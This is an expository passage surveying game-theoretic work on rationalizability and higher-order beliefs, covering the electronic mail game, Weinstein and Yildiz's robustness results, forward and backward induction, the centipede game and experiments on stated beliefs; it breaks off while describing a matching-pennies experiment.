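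An observer who sees both firms' choices can learn more, even if she knows only the set. Suppose both firms have a cost of 4. With commonly believed beliefs, their prices differ by (m − n)/6, at most 0.67. If mistakes are possible, one firm can charge 13 while the other charges 15. In the quantity game, the total is more informative than the difference. Two firms with a slope of 2 sell between 3.23 and 4.38 units in total if their beliefs are commonly believed, but between 2.08 and 5.53 if they may be mistaken.

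### Where the theorem stops

Van Sloun describes the restriction to one dimension as a limitation. The theorem doesn't cover a firm that chooses both a price and a quality, or one that is unsure of both its rival's cost and its rival's capacity. With two unknowns, it may not be clear which of two beliefs is higher. The model also gives a player the same set of parameter beliefs whatever his own parameter is, although a firm with high costs might reasonably suspect that its rival's costs are high too. Battigalli (2026) takes a more general approach in *Static Games with Incomplete Information*, letting the restrictions on a player's beliefs depend on what he knows.

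Another restriction is that players are certain what an opponent with a given parameter will choose. Battigalli (2026), in *Nice Games*, calls point rationalizability "just an auxiliary analytical tool with no conceptual justification", but proves that it gives the right answer in a large class of games. In these games, each player chooses from an interval, payoffs are continuous, and, for any given choices by the others, a player's payoff falls as he moves away from his best choice in either direction. Battigalli extends the result to unknown parameters, but lets players hold any belief about them, so it doesn't directly cover van Sloun's restricted sets. Requiring certainty makes no difference in van Sloun's two examples because, as in the duopoly, only the rival's average choice matters. The average for each parameter value also survives, because the surviving choices form an interval.

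Van Sloun also lists an unnecessary restriction. To check increasing differences with three or more players, he requires that the effect of one opponent's choice on a player's gain from choosing more doesn't depend on another opponent's choice. This excludes cases like Battigalli's example of a team whose output is the product of its members' efforts, where your colleague's effort makes yours more valuable only if the third member works too. But players in van Sloun's model treat their opponents as independent, so we can raise a player's belief about one opponent at a time without lowering his expected gain from choosing more at any step.

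Adding firms can also make beliefs about parameters irrelevant to which choices survive. Battigalli shows that when three or more identical firms with known costs choose quantities, every quantity from zero to the monopoly output survives. Suppose the price exceeds the cost by 12 − Q when total sales are Q. A monopolist would sell 6. With three firms, a firm should sell nothing if it expects its two rivals to sell 6 each, and 6 if it expects them to sell nothing. Quantities in between are best replies to expectations in between, so no round deletes any quantity from 0 to 6. With two firms, only 4 survives. Uncertainty about rivals' costs can't widen the range for three firms, because no firm would sell more than a monopolist with the same cost.

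Parameter beliefs can also be irrelevant when only one choice survives. In another of Battigalli's examples, two players each receive an envelope containing a whole number of euros up to a known maximum. Each sees only his own amount and can offer to exchange envelopes for a small fee, which he pays even if the other doesn't agree. A player with the maximum never offers. A player with one euro less could gain only from someone with the maximum, so he doesn't offer either, and the same reasoning applies to every lower amount. Under common belief in rationality, nobody offers, whatever the players believe about the amounts or about each other's beliefs.

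## Do small mistakes about beliefs matter?

In the price game, each level of firm 1's beliefs about costs affects its price half as much as the level before, so all its beliefs from the eleventh level up can together change the price by less than 0.002. This is reassuring, because nobody can observe beliefs at the eleventh level, and the firm itself may have no settled view at that level. But when a game has several rationalizable choices, beliefs at these high levels can determine what a player does.

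### The electronic mail game

Ariel Rubinstein showed this in 1989 with the *electronic mail game*. Weinstein and Yildiz, in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, use a version in which Row and Column each attack or wait, and their payoffs depend on a parameter θ.

| | attack | wait |
|---|---|---|
| **attack** | θ, θ | θ − 1, 0 |
| **wait** | 0, θ − 1 | 0, 0 |

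If θ is −0.4, attacking always loses, so a rational player waits. If θ is 0.4, attacking is worth 0.4 if the other player also attacks and −0.6 if not, so attacking is rational for a player who thinks the other will attack with probability at least 0.6. If it is common knowledge that θ is 0.4, both choices are rationalizable, and the players do best if both attack.

Now suppose the two values are equally likely and only Row learns which is true. If it is 0.4, his computer automatically sends Column a message. Her computer confirms it, his computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message is lost with probability 1/2, and the exchange stops once one is lost. Each player sees only what their own computer has sent and received.

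1. If θ is −0.4, Row waits.
2. If Column has received nothing, either θ is −0.4, which had probability 1/2, or the first message failed, which had probability 1/4. She therefore gives −0.4 a probability of 2/3. Attacking is worth at most 2/3 × (−1.4) + 1/3 × 0.4 = −0.8, so she waits.
3. If Row has sent a message and received no confirmation, he knows that θ is 0.4, but he thinks his message failed with probability 2/3. In that case Column waits. Attacking is worth at most 1/3 × 0.4 − 2/3 × 0.6 = −0.27, so he waits too.
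4. If Column has confirmed one message and heard nothing more, she thinks her confirmation failed with probability 2/3. Row is then in the position just described and waits, so she also waits.

The same argument applies to any number of messages. After twenty, both players know that θ is 0.4, know that the other knows it, and so on for many levels, yet both still wait.

Even if only 1% of messages fail, so that the exchange lasts a hundred messages on average, a player whose last message went unanswered thinks there is a 1/1.99 chance, slightly more than half, that it failed. The other player then waits with probability above 0.4, which is enough to make attacking a mistake.

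Attacking can also become the only rationalizable choice. Replace −0.4 with 1.2, which makes attacking better whatever the other player does, and let half the messages fail again. If Column has received nothing, she thinks θ is 1.2 with probability 2/3, so attacking is worth at least 2/3 × 1.2 − 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.6. If Row's first message goes unanswered, he thinks Column attacks with probability at least 2/3, which is above 0.6, so he attacks. Everyone attacks, however many messages arrive. After twenty messages, the players' beliefs about θ agree with those in the first version for many levels, but their only rationalizable choice is now to attack.

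### Any rationalizable choice can become the only one

Weinstein and Yildiz proved in 2007 that this can happen in any finite game that satisfies a *richness condition*, meaning that every choice strictly dominates the player's other choices at some possible parameter value. If a player's beliefs about the parameter come from a finite table of types, then for any of his rationalizable choices and any number k, there is another belief hierarchy that almost agrees with his up to level k and for which that choice is the only rationalizable one. The first k levels may have to change slightly to break ties, and the levels beyond k can differ completely.

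The three-by-three game shows how this works. Suppose both players have the payoffs in the table, and Row is certain of this and certain that Column is too. But he also thinks that Column thinks he is wrong about her payoffs, and that he believes they make one of her choices dominant. His own choice then depends on which one it is:

- If it is f, the Row whom Column has in mind will choose c. Column will therefore choose d, and Row should choose a.
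- If it is e, the Row whom Column has in mind will choose b. Column will choose e, and Row should choose b.
- If it is d, the Row whom Column has in mind will choose a. Column will choose f, and Row should choose c.

Nobody in this story has the unusual payoffs, and neither player thinks anybody does. The payoffs appear only at the third level of Row's beliefs, and with a longer chain of beliefs they could first appear at the hundredth.

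This is a problem for theories that select among rationalizable choices. Nash equilibrium predicts b in this game, but an analyst who has checked ninety-nine levels of Row's beliefs can't rule out a doubt at the hundredth that leaves a as Row's only rationalizable choice. Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that a prediction is robust to such changes only if it holds for every rationalizable choice. If there is only one rationalizable choice to begin with, as in the game with rows T, M and B, a small enough change in beliefs doesn't alter it.

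Weinstein and Yildiz treat the difference between two belief hierarchies as small if the hierarchies nearly agree up to a high level. They have in mind an analyst who can observe only finitely many levels of belief, with some error. Even the strongest possible disagreement at level 100 therefore counts as small.

One could instead look at the probabilities before anyone learns anything. In both versions of the e-mail game, θ started with only an even chance of being 0.4. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris required that chance to be close to 1. Under their requirement, a nearby model can still make everyone wait, but none can make everyone attack. Waiting spreads even if the bad value and message failures each have a probability of 1%, because a Column who hears nothing then thinks the two explanations are about equally likely. For attacking to spread, players must assign probability at least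 0.6 to their last message having failed, which requires at least a third of messages to fail. Silence is then only weak evidence that θ is 1.2, so Column won't attack unless that value was fairly likely from the start. Weinstein and Yildiz accept this approach where there was an earlier stage with known probabilities, but think that players often just have their beliefs, without any such stage.

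### Prices and quantities

The richness condition is often implausible. For example, if everyone knows that bidders in an auction don't care how they lose, a low bid can't be strictly dominant. In *Sensitivity of Equilibrium Behavior to Higher-Order Beliefs in Nice Games*, Weinstein and Yildiz drop the condition for games where players choose from an interval and always have exactly one best reply, as firms often do when they set prices or quantities.

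When an equilibrium covers every type from every finite table, we can find the choices it assigns to types whose first k levels of belief are identical by starting with all the choices it assigns to anyone and taking best replies k times. High levels of belief hardly matter if each round brings the choices closer together, but even a tiny doubt can matter a great deal if each round spreads them out.

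Suppose four firms choose quantities, and the price exceeds their cost by 12 − Q when total sales are Q. Each firm's best quantity is 6 minus half of what its rivals sell, so in equilibrium each sells 2.4. If a firm expects each of its three rivals to sell 0.01 more than this, it sells 0.015 less. If it instead expects each rival to hold that belief and so sell 0.015 less, it sells 0.0225 more. The change grows by half with each added level of beliefs about beliefs, and after fourteen levels it exceeds 2.4. A slight doubt about the size of the market, many levels up, can therefore lead a firm to sell nothing, or to sell the monopoly quantity of 6 because it expects its rivals to sell nothing.

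With two firms, the change halves at each level and shrinks toward zero, as in the price game, but with three it stays the same size. Weinstein and Yildiz prove that with enough firms, we can't rule out any quantity from zero to the monopoly output. This holds even if the firms have common knowledge of the payoffs to within an arbitrarily small margin and know the exact payoffs up to an arbitrarily high level.

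### Closeness at every level

Some replies to Weinstein and Yildiz question their measure of closeness. In the e-mail game, the way messages travel keeps the players from attacking. Suppose instead that a mediator writes to both players at once when θ is 0.4, and each message fails with probability 1%. A player who receives a message assigns probability 0.99 to the other having received one too. If the other attacks on receiving it, attacking is worth 0.99 − 0.6 = 0.39, so attacking is rational for both. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* uses such a mediator and concludes that the communication protocol matters more than the number of levels of knowledge.

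Dov Monderer and Dov Samet's notion of *common p-belief* captures the difference. Players have common p-belief in something if they each give it probability at least p, give probability at least p to the others doing so, and so on at every level. With the mediator, players who have both received a message have common 0.99-belief that θ is 0.4. In the original e-mail game, however many messages arrive, they have common p-belief in this only for p up to 1/3, or just under 1/2 if failures are rare. Both limits are below the 0.6 that attacking requires.

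Chen and colleagues proved in 2010 that hierarchies lead to similar behaviour when they are similar at *all* levels, within one margin of error for the whole hierarchy. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris had earlier defined closeness by the choices that hierarchies allow. These measures restore continuity, but they don't help an analyst who has evidence only about the first few levels. The analyst would need some other reason, such as a public announcement, to think that the later levels are similar.

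Rejecting the richness condition does less to avoid the discontinuity. The condition essentially drops every assumption of common knowledge about payoffs, which Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, considers unnecessarily demanding in many settings. But his results show that the discontinuity can arise even when one drops far fewer of these assumptions.

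### Players who may stop reasoning

Weinstein and Yildiz assume all players have beliefs at every level, and that this is common belief. Heifetz and Kets (2018), in *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*, let players have a finite *depth of reasoning*. A player of depth 1 has beliefs about the parameter but none about what the other player believes, so he treats any choice by the other as possible.

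In their example, the payoffs are those of the e-mail game, but θ is either 2 or −1. A player who thinks these values equally likely expects 0.5 from attacking if the other player also attacks, and −0.5 if he attacks alone. If he has depth 1, either choice is rational for him and remains so if his belief about θ changes slightly, and he has no higher-order beliefs that could also change. Either choice is therefore also rational for a depth-2 player who has the same belief about θ and is certain that he faces such an opponent. The same argument applies at every finite depth.

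The same reasoning extends to players of infinite depth. If such a player thinks his opponent is one of these finite-depth players, he can rationally make either choice. So can a second infinite-depth player who thinks his opponent is the first. Heifetz and Kets repeat this step to reach players who believe, up to any finite level, that everyone has infinite depth. Both choices remain rationalizable for these players after any small change in beliefs.

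In the e-mail game, a chain of beliefs ends in a player with a dominant choice, and that choice determines all the others. Here the chain ends in a player who could choose either action. Heifetz and Kets also construct models in which every strict equilibrium, where each player has a single best reply, is robust to small changes. An analyst can then predict that both players attack, but needs a further reason to choose that equilibrium over the one in which both wait. The result depends on treating players whose beliefs stop at different levels as far apart, so the analyst must be able to tell that a player has no beliefs beyond his last level.

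### Players who may doubt each other's rationality

Rubinstein found it hard to believe that people who had exchanged many messages would still wait. He suspected that the theory goes wrong because it relies on mathematical induction, which people don't use when they reason. Germano, Weinstein and Zuazo-Garin (2020), in *Uncertain rationality, depth of reasoning and robustness in games with incomplete information*, examine this idea by replacing certainty that others are rational with a level of confidence for each step of the argument.

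Suppose confidence is 0.9 at every step, whatever messages the players have seen. If Row's first message goes unanswered, he assigns probability 2/3 to Column having received nothing, and probability at least 0.9 to her waiting in that case. So he expects her to wait with probability at least 0.6, and he waits too. The same numbers apply at each later step, so the players still wait after any number of messages.

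Now suppose confidence falls by 10% at each step, from 0.9 at the first to 0.81 at the second, and so on. By the fifth step it is 0.59, and a player can be sure only that the other waits with probability at least 2/3 × 0.59 = 0.39. This is below 0.4, so attacking can be rational again for a player who has exchanged enough messages.

Germano and colleagues prove that both patterns are general. If confidence stays above some threshold at every level, small changes in beliefs can still single out one choice, at least among those that are strict best replies. If confidence falls to zero as the levels rise, however slowly, every such choice remains rationalizable after a small enough change. Fading confidence seems more natural, since each level relies on a longer chain of other people's reasoning, but experiments are needed to show how far people actually reason.

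### Belief in rationality with probability p

Doubts about rationality also matter when everyone knows the payoffs. In the game with rows T, M and B, M is never rational, and L is rational for Column only if she assigns M a probability of at least 1/5. Suppose each player assigns probability at least p to the other being rational, at least p to the other being rational and holding this same belief, and so on. If p is 0.9, Column assigns M a probability of at most 0.1, so she should choose R. Row then assigns R a probability of at least 0.9, so he should choose B. R and B are the only choices that survive for any p above 0.8. Below that, L becomes rational for Column, and T then becomes rational for a Row who expects L.

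Germano and colleagues prove that in any finite game, small enough doubts about rationality leave the rationalizable choices unchanged. But selections from among those choices can change when beliefs about payoffs change slightly.

Germano and Zuazo-Garin (2012) show in *Approximate Knowledge of Rationality and Correlated Equilibria* that without a common prior, believing with probability p that others are rational doesn't restrict what players actually do, because everyone may be irrational and think everyone else rational. With a common prior, Column's beliefs about Row must be right on average, so if she always thinks him rational with probability at least 0.9, he can choose M at most a tenth of the time. As p approaches 1, the possible distributions of choices approach the correlated equilibria.

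### Believing some players rational and not others

A single probability p applies equally to all opponents, but people often trust only some opponents to reason well. Shi and Naumov (2024), in *Uncommon Belief in Rationality*, represent this with a graph. Each node is a rational player, and an arrow from one player to another means that the first believes the second to be rational. A path of arrows represents a chain of beliefs, such as a's belief that b believes that c is rational. A player can appear more than once, as he really is and as someone mistakenly imagines him.

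In one example, two adults and a child each name a whole number from 1 to 10, trying to get as close as possible to two-thirds of the average of the other two numbers. The highest target is 6.67, so a rational player never names more than 7. If everyone expects the others to name at most 7, the highest target is 4.67 and nobody names more than 5. Under common belief in rationality, players can repeat this reasoning, which lowers the limit to 3, then 2, and finally 1.

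Now suppose the adults believe each other rational, and commonly believe this, but think the child might name any number. In the second round, an adult expects at most 7 from the other adult and 10 from the child. The highest target is then 2/3 × 8.5 = 5.67, so the limit is 6. In the third round, the highest target is 2/3 × 8 = 5.33, so the limit is 5. In the fourth, the highest target is exactly 5, so the limit stays at 5 and the process stops.

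The adults may underestimate the child. If she is rational and knows what they think of her, she expects each adult to name at most 5, so her target is at most 3.33 and she names at most 3. If she instead wrongly thinks that all three share common belief in rationality, she expects both adults to name 1 and names 1 too.

| What the players believe | Adults can name | Child can name |
|---|---|---|
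| All three share common belief in rationality | 1 | 1 |
| Adults trust only each other, and the child is irrational | 1 to 5 | 1 to 10 |
| Adults trust only each other, and the child is rational and knows this | 1 to 5 | 1 to 3 |
| Adults trust only each other, and the child is rational but thinks they trust her | 1 to 5 | 1 |

The child is equally rational in the last two rows, and in both she believes the adults are equally rational. The rows differ only in whether she is right about the adults' opinion of her. If both adults name 5, her best number is 3, but she names 1 if she is wrong about their opinion.

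### Players who read the same data differently

Whether players can have large doubts at distant levels depends partly on where their beliefs come from. In Liang (2020), *Games of Incomplete Information Played By Statisticians*, players learn about a parameter from shared data but may interpret the data differently. A set of reasonable *learning rules* is common knowledge, and each rule turns the data into a belief. Each player's belief comes from one of these rules, each player is certain that the others' beliefs do too, and so on. The rules and data give a set of possible beliefs about the parameter, like van Sloun's set, and players can be wrong about which of these beliefs another player holds.

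In one of Liang's examples, two governors choose between a strong and a weak lockdown. A strong lockdown costs 1 and stops the disease only if both governors choose it. Otherwise each state loses β, the disease's unknown growth rate, on top of any lockdown cost. The weak lockdown is dominant if β is below 1, while both lockdowns are rationalizable if β is commonly known to be above 1. The governors estimate β from public case numbers, and every reasonable belief lies within a confidence interval around the estimate.

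If the interval for β runs from 1.2 to 1.8, the strong lockdown is rationalizable whatever beliefs within that interval the governors attribute to each other. If it runs from 0.9 to 1.8, a governor who is sure that β is 1.5 may think the other governor is sure it is 0.9 and will choose the weak lockdown. The strong lockdown is then not rational for him, although his own estimate favours it.

Liang measures an analyst's confidence in a choice with two probabilities, taken over the data the players might see. The lower is the probability that the choice is rationalizable for *every* permitted belief hierarchy, and the upper is the probability that it is rationalizable for *some* permitted one. Both approach 1 as the data grow if two conditions hold:

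- The choice is *strictly rationalizable* under the belief to which all the learning rules eventually lead. This means that it survives even if each choice must be the only best reply to the belief that supports it.
- The learning rules converge *uniformly*, so that with enough data even the slowest rule gives a belief close to the final one.

If the second condition holds and the choice isn't rationalizable under the final belief, both probabilities approach 0. Weinstein and Yildiz's result doesn't apply, because the shared data restrict every level of belief at once. Once the whole interval lies above 1, no level of belief can include a governor for whom the weak lockdown is dominant.

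Uniform convergence can fail even if every learning rule eventually converges to the truth. Liang considers a seller who must pay to enter a market, where he can offer a good of unknown value to a buyer at a fixed price. If they share the same belief about its value, entering isn't rationalizable, because they can't both expect to gain enough from the sale. But the learning rules may allow any prior strictly between 0 and 1, and any view of how informative the data are, from almost useless to almost perfect. Then, however much data the players have seen, some rule leaves a person nearly certain that the good is worthless and another leaves a person nearly certain that it is valuable, so the seller can still have a reason to enter.

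## Can players go on thinking others are right about them once moves are seen?

In the games so far, players chose without seeing the others' moves, so nothing during the game could contradict their beliefs. When players move in turn, Bob may be certain that Ann will stop the game at once and then see her continue. Because he gave this zero probability, he can't use the usual rules of conditional probability to update his beliefs. A type in such a game must therefore include a belief for every point at which the player might have to move, including points he is certain play won't reach. Players now choose *plans*, which specify a move for each point they might reach.

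Bob also has to explain what he saw. Either Ann acted against her own interest, or she expects something different from what he thought she expected.

### Explaining a surprising move

*Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2001) uses a game in which Ann can stay out, which gives each player 2, or go in. If she goes in, the two play the game below, where Ann picks the row and neither player sees the other's choice.

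| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Suppose Bob is certain that Ann is rational and that she expects him to choose R. Going in is then worth at most 1 to her, so he is certain that she will stay out. If she goes in anyway, he has to give up one of the two beliefs:

- If he still thinks she expects R, he must conclude that going in was irrational.
- If he still thinks she is rational, he must conclude that she plans to choose T, since only T can give her more than 2. For this plan to be rational, she must expect L with probability at least 2/3. Bob should then choose L.

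The second way of reasoning is *forward induction*, in which a player explains a surprising move by a rational plan whenever there is one. Battigalli and Siniscalchi define it through *strong belief*. Bob strongly believes that Ann is rational if he is certain of it at the start and stays certain as long as some rational plan of hers could have led to what he has seen. If Ann thinks Bob reasons this way, she expects him to choose L, so she goes in and chooses T.

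In this game, forward induction is compatible with the correct beliefs assumption, because Bob infers that Ann expects L and she does. The game also has an equilibrium in which Ann stays out because she expects R, but forward induction eliminates it.

The argument can fail in a table with only a few types. If every rational type of Ann in the table expects R, Bob has no rational explanation for her going in, so strong belief in her rationality no longer restricts what he believes. Battigalli and Siniscalchi therefore use a model that contains every possible belief hierarchy.

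### Crediting others with as much reasoning as possible

Bob may be able to conclude more than that Ann is rational. *Common strong belief in rationality* requires him to credit her with as much reasoning as her moves allow:

1. He believes that she is rational, unless no rational plan of hers could have led to what he has seen.
2. He also believes that she applies step 1 to him, unless no rational plan of an Ann who does so could have led to what he has seen. In that case he falls back on step 1.
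3. He also believes that she applies step 2 to him, with the same exception, and so on without end.

Players who reason like this choose the plans that Pearce called *extensive-form rationalizable* in 1984. Battigalli and Siniscalchi want to make the assumptions behind this reasoning explicit. They consider some of them rather strong, and they don't recommend it as the right theory of forward induction.

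Battigalli and Siniscalchi use a game of Philip Reny's to show that the fallback in step 2 is necessary. In the game, Ann and Bob take turns, starting with Ann, and each can stop or continue.

| Who stops the game | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, at her first move | 3 | 0 |
| Bob, at his first move | 1 | 2 |
| Ann, at her second move | 2 | 1 |
| Bob, at his second move | 0 | 3 |
| Nobody | 4 | 0 |

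If Ann continues once and then stops, she gets at most 2, so she would do better to stop at once and get 3. A rational Ann who continues must therefore plan to continue again, hoping to get 4. Her expected payoff from this plan is at least 3 only if she thinks the probability that Bob will continue at both his moves is at least 2/3. But a rational Bob stops at his second move, because that gives him 3 instead of 0. So if Ann continues, Bob can't believe both that she is rational and that she thinks he is rational.

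If he follows forward induction, he still thinks she is rational and concludes that she expects him to continue to the end. He expects her to continue again, so he continues, planning to stop at his second move and get 3.

### Why Ann must think Bob would be wrong

If Ann believes before she moves that Bob is rational, she is certain that he would stop at his second move. If she also believes that he strongly believes in her rationality, she must think that, if she continued, he would conclude that she expects him to continue to the end. She doesn't expect that, so she must think that he would be wrong about her.

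Battigalli and De Vito (2021), in *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games*, analyse a game of the same form. They call the version of Ann that Bob would imagine a "simpleton", because she naively expects him to continue at every move. The actual Ann expects Bob to take her for a simpleton if she continues.

Perea proved in 2017 that this kind of conflict arises in many games with several moves. It can arise from just the first two layers of extensive-form rationalizability, which require players to be rational and to strongly believe that the others are. The correct beliefs assumption can fail there even if it covers only what a player expects others to do and not his whole belief hierarchy. Perea concludes that forward induction leads away from equilibrium reasoning.

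In Reny's game, Ann can still think Bob is right about her at the start. He may be certain that she will stop at once, and that she does so because she expects him to stop at his second move. She thinks he would become wrong about her only if she continued, which she doesn't plan to do. But to decide whether to continue, she has to consider how he would respond, and his response would depend on the mistaken belief he would then hold.

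A player who expresses common belief in rationality is certain that the others do too. However, Perea (2010) points out in *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning* that a player who expresses common strong belief in rationality may have to believe, after a surprise, that his opponent does not express it.

We can see why the conflict is hard to avoid. Suppose that Ann's actual expectations make it irrational for her to let Bob move, but that other expectations would make it rational. If she lets him move anyway, a Bob who follows forward induction will ascribe those other expectations to her, and he will be wrong. To avoid the conflict, every point at which Bob might move must therefore meet one of two conditions:

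- Ann's actual expectations make some plan that leads there rational.
- No expectations make any plan that leads there rational.

The game with the outside option can meet the first condition, because going in is rational if Ann expects L. Reny's game would meet the second if stopping at once gave Ann 5. Continuing would then be irrational whatever she expected, so forward induction would no longer restrict how Bob explains it, and he could keep his original belief about her expectations. Perea (2017) classified the games in which equilibrium reasoning is consistent with the first two layers and found very few.

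### Treating the move as a mistake

Players can instead treat a surprising move as a slip. Reinhard Selten took this approach in 1975 with his idea of a "trembling hand", which occasionally makes a move the player didn't intend. If Ann continues in Reny's game, Bob thinks she meant to stop. He doesn't change his mind about what she expects from him or what she will do next, so she can go on thinking that he is right about her.

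This fits well with *backward induction*, which solves a game by working back from the end. At his second move, Bob would stop, because he prefers 3 to 0. Ann would therefore stop at her second move, since 2 is better than 0. Bob would then stop at his first move, since 2 is better than 1, so Ann stops at once. Forward induction also leads Ann to stop at once, but it gives a different prediction of what Bob would do if she continued.

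Battigalli and De Vito separate what a player plans from what he does in order to describe mistakes precisely. They assume that players plan optimally and always believe that the others will follow their plans from now on, even if they haven't so far. If players commonly believe this whatever happens, their plans and beliefs are those of backward induction in any game where players move one at a time, see all earlier moves and face no relevant ties.

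The best-known equilibrium theory of this kind is *sequential equilibrium*, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982. It requires players to expect rational moves from each point in the game onward, and to have correct beliefs. Perea considers the second requirement hard to justify when a game is played only once, so his *common belief in future rationality* keeps only the first. At every point in the game, a player believes that the others will move rationally from then on, that they always believe the same of their opponents, and so on. In games like Reny's, this leaves only the backward-induction plans. Players can then be right about each other even though the theory doesn't assume it, as in the game with rows T, M and B.

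Theories that treat surprising moves as mistakes ignore what a move may reveal about the player's purpose. *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (2026) examines *strong consistency*, a condition on beliefs under which a player is assumed to have departed from his plan only where needed to explain how play reached its current point. This condition depends only on the order of moves and on what players see, whereas forward induction also depends on what the player had to gain.

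In the game with the outside option, it is hard to believe that Ann gave up a certain payoff of 2 to choose B, which can give her at most 1. The idea that Ann moved deliberately is less convincing in Reny's game, because forward induction requires Bob to believe that Ann thinks he will probably throw away a payoff of 3 at the end. A mistake may well be more likely, but then it is odd for Bob to be certain that she won't make another.

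Many economists have tried to combine the two approaches by using forward induction to choose among sequential equilibria. Perea objects that this method fails when a game has only one sequential equilibrium. Reny's game has only one, the backward-induction equilibrium, in which Bob would stop at his first move, so the method can't produce the forward-induction plan.

Common belief in future rationality is also odd because the order of moves matters even when nobody sees them. Perea's example has the same structure as the game with rows T, M and B. If Row and Column choose simultaneously, only B and R are possible. But if Row chooses first and Column doesn't see his choice, that choice is already in the past when she moves, so believing in his *future* rationality doesn't stop her from thinking that he chose M. She may therefore choose L, and Row may choose T, expecting this. Extensive-form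 rationalizability gives B and R in both cases.

Forward induction has a different drawback. If Reny's game started with Bob's first move, he would stop, because he would expect Ann to stop next. If he then learned that Ann had earlier turned down 3, forward induction would make him continue. Learning about an earlier move would overturn his reasoning. Meier and Perea (2024), in *Forward Induction in a Backward Inductive Manner*, propose that such information should only refine a player's reasoning. Their concept does this by applying forward induction in a backward-inductive way.

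Meier and Perea also prove that if we don't assume correct beliefs, the backward-induction approach allows every outcome that common strong belief in rationality allows. The converse is false, because only the backward-induction approach allows Ann to stay out in the game with the outside option.

### The centipede game

Robert Rosenthal introduced the *centipede game* in 1981. *On the Centipede Game* (Aumann 1998) uses a version with the following payoffs when there are four moves.

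| Who stops the game | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, at her first move | 2 | 1 |
| Bob, at his first move | 1 | 4 |
| Ann, at her second move | 4 | 3 |
| Bob, at his second move | 3 | 6 |
| Nobody | 6 | 5 |

At every move, a player who expects the other to stop next does better by stopping now. By backward induction, Ann stops at once. Both players would gain from continuing for a while, and people in experiments usually do continue.

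*Backwards induction in the centipede game* (1999) describes a familiar objection to the backwards induction argument, which assumes that common belief in rationality lasts throughout the game. If the argument is sound and Ann continues anyway, Bob may reasonably doubt that she is rational, or that she believes he is. Without common belief in rationality, we can no longer use the argument to predict what Bob would do, and Ann's reason for stopping depended on that prediction.

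Aumann avoided this objection by requiring players to be rational only at points that play reaches, so his proof doesn't depend on what they would do elsewhere. Suppose it is common knowledge at the start that players will be rational at every point reached, and that the latest point play can reach consistent with this common knowledge is Ann's second move. If play gets there, Bob continued at his first move knowing that play would go no further than Ann's next move. He therefore knew he would get 3, although stopping would have given him 4. So he wasn't rational at a point that play reached, which contradicts the assumption. A similar argument rules out every other point after Ann's first move, so she stops at once.

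Dov Samet showed in 2013 that the result fails if we replace knowledge with belief. An example with two types for each player shows why.

| A player of type | is certain at the start that the other is | plans to |
|---|---|---|
| Ann 1 | Bob 1 | continue, then stop |
| Ann 2 | Bob 2 | stop at once |
| Bob 1 | Ann 2 | continue, then stop |
| Bob 2 | Ann 2 | stop |

Both Bob types are certain that Ann will stop at once, so both are surprised if she continues. Bob 1 then expects her to continue again, which would let him get 6 by stopping at his second move. Bob 2 expects her to stop at her second move, so he stops at his first and gets 4.

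Ann 1 expects Bob to continue at his first move and stop at his second. Her best plan is to continue and then stop, which gives her 4. Ann 2 expects Bob to stop at his first move, so she takes 2 at once. In every pairing of an Ann with a Bob, each move actually made is rational given what the player believes at that moment. Since these are the only types, this is common belief at the start. Yet if Ann 1 meets Bob 1, play continues until Ann's second move, and she gets 4 and Bob gets 3.

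Aumann's argument fails here because Bob 1 didn't think this course of play was possible. He was certain that Ann would stop at once, and when she didn't, he wrongly expected her to continue twice. If he had had knowledge instead of mere belief, he could not have ruled out what actually happened. Ann 1 isn't wrong about anything. She is certain that she faces Bob 1, so she is also certain that his beliefs about her are wrong.

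Samet proved that backward induction follows again if each player also believes that everyone's beliefs are correct. Suppose they believe this in every situation the model covers. If Ann considers a situation possible, she must think that Bob's beliefs in it are correct, so he must have considered it possible from the start. Nothing that happens in it can then surprise him, and the same is true with the players reversed. Aumann's argument therefore applies to every situation the players consider possible, so Ann is certain that she will stop at once, and she does stop because she isn't wrong about her own choice.

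Common strong belief in rationality also leads Ann to stop at once, but for a different reason. If she continued, Bob would credit her with the most sophisticated reasoning that could explain her move. He would conclude that she knows he would stop at his second move but thinks there is at least a 1/3 chance that he will continue at his first. He would then expect her to stop at her second move, so he would stop at his first, and Ann foresees this. Battigalli and Siniscalchi prove that common strong belief in rationality always leads to the backward-induction outcome when players move one at a time, see all earlier moves and are never indifferent between outcomes. But in the centipede game, Ann is certain that Bob would stop at his first move, so she must think that he would misjudge her expectations if she continued.

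## Are people right about each other's beliefs in experiments?

Experimenters can't observe belief hierarchies, so they either ask people what they believe or infer it from their choices. Inference works only if people's choices fit their beliefs, so it helps to start with experiments that record both.

### Do people act on the beliefs they state?

In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (2008), Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker had subjects play 14 two-player games with three choices each and state what they expected their opponents to do. On average, subjects failed to choose the best reply to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games, compared with two thirds if they had chosen at random. Even after allowing for random errors, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker rejected the hypothesis that subjects chose and stated beliefs based on the same underlying beliefs, so carelessness alone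 doesn't explain the failures. Subjects seemed to pay more attention to their opponents' incentives when they stated beliefs than when they chose.

Rey-Biel (2009), in *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*, found a higher rate in ten similar games played by people who had not studied economics. In these games, 67% of choices were best replies to stated beliefs and 70% matched the equilibrium. The share matching the equilibrium was highest, at 78%, in games where one player's gain was always the other's loss. Those games are simpler to think about because players don't have to wonder whether the other player cares about their joint payoff.

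When a player's choice doesn't fit their stated belief, they may have chosen poorly or their belief may be unstable. To separate these explanations, Friedman and Ward's *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games* (2019) used six versions of matching pennies that differed in one payoff.

| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| **up** | X, 0 | 0, 20 |
| **down** | 0, 20 | 20, 0 |

Each point raised a subject's chance of winning a prize. Subjects kept the same role throughout, played each version several times and received no feedback.

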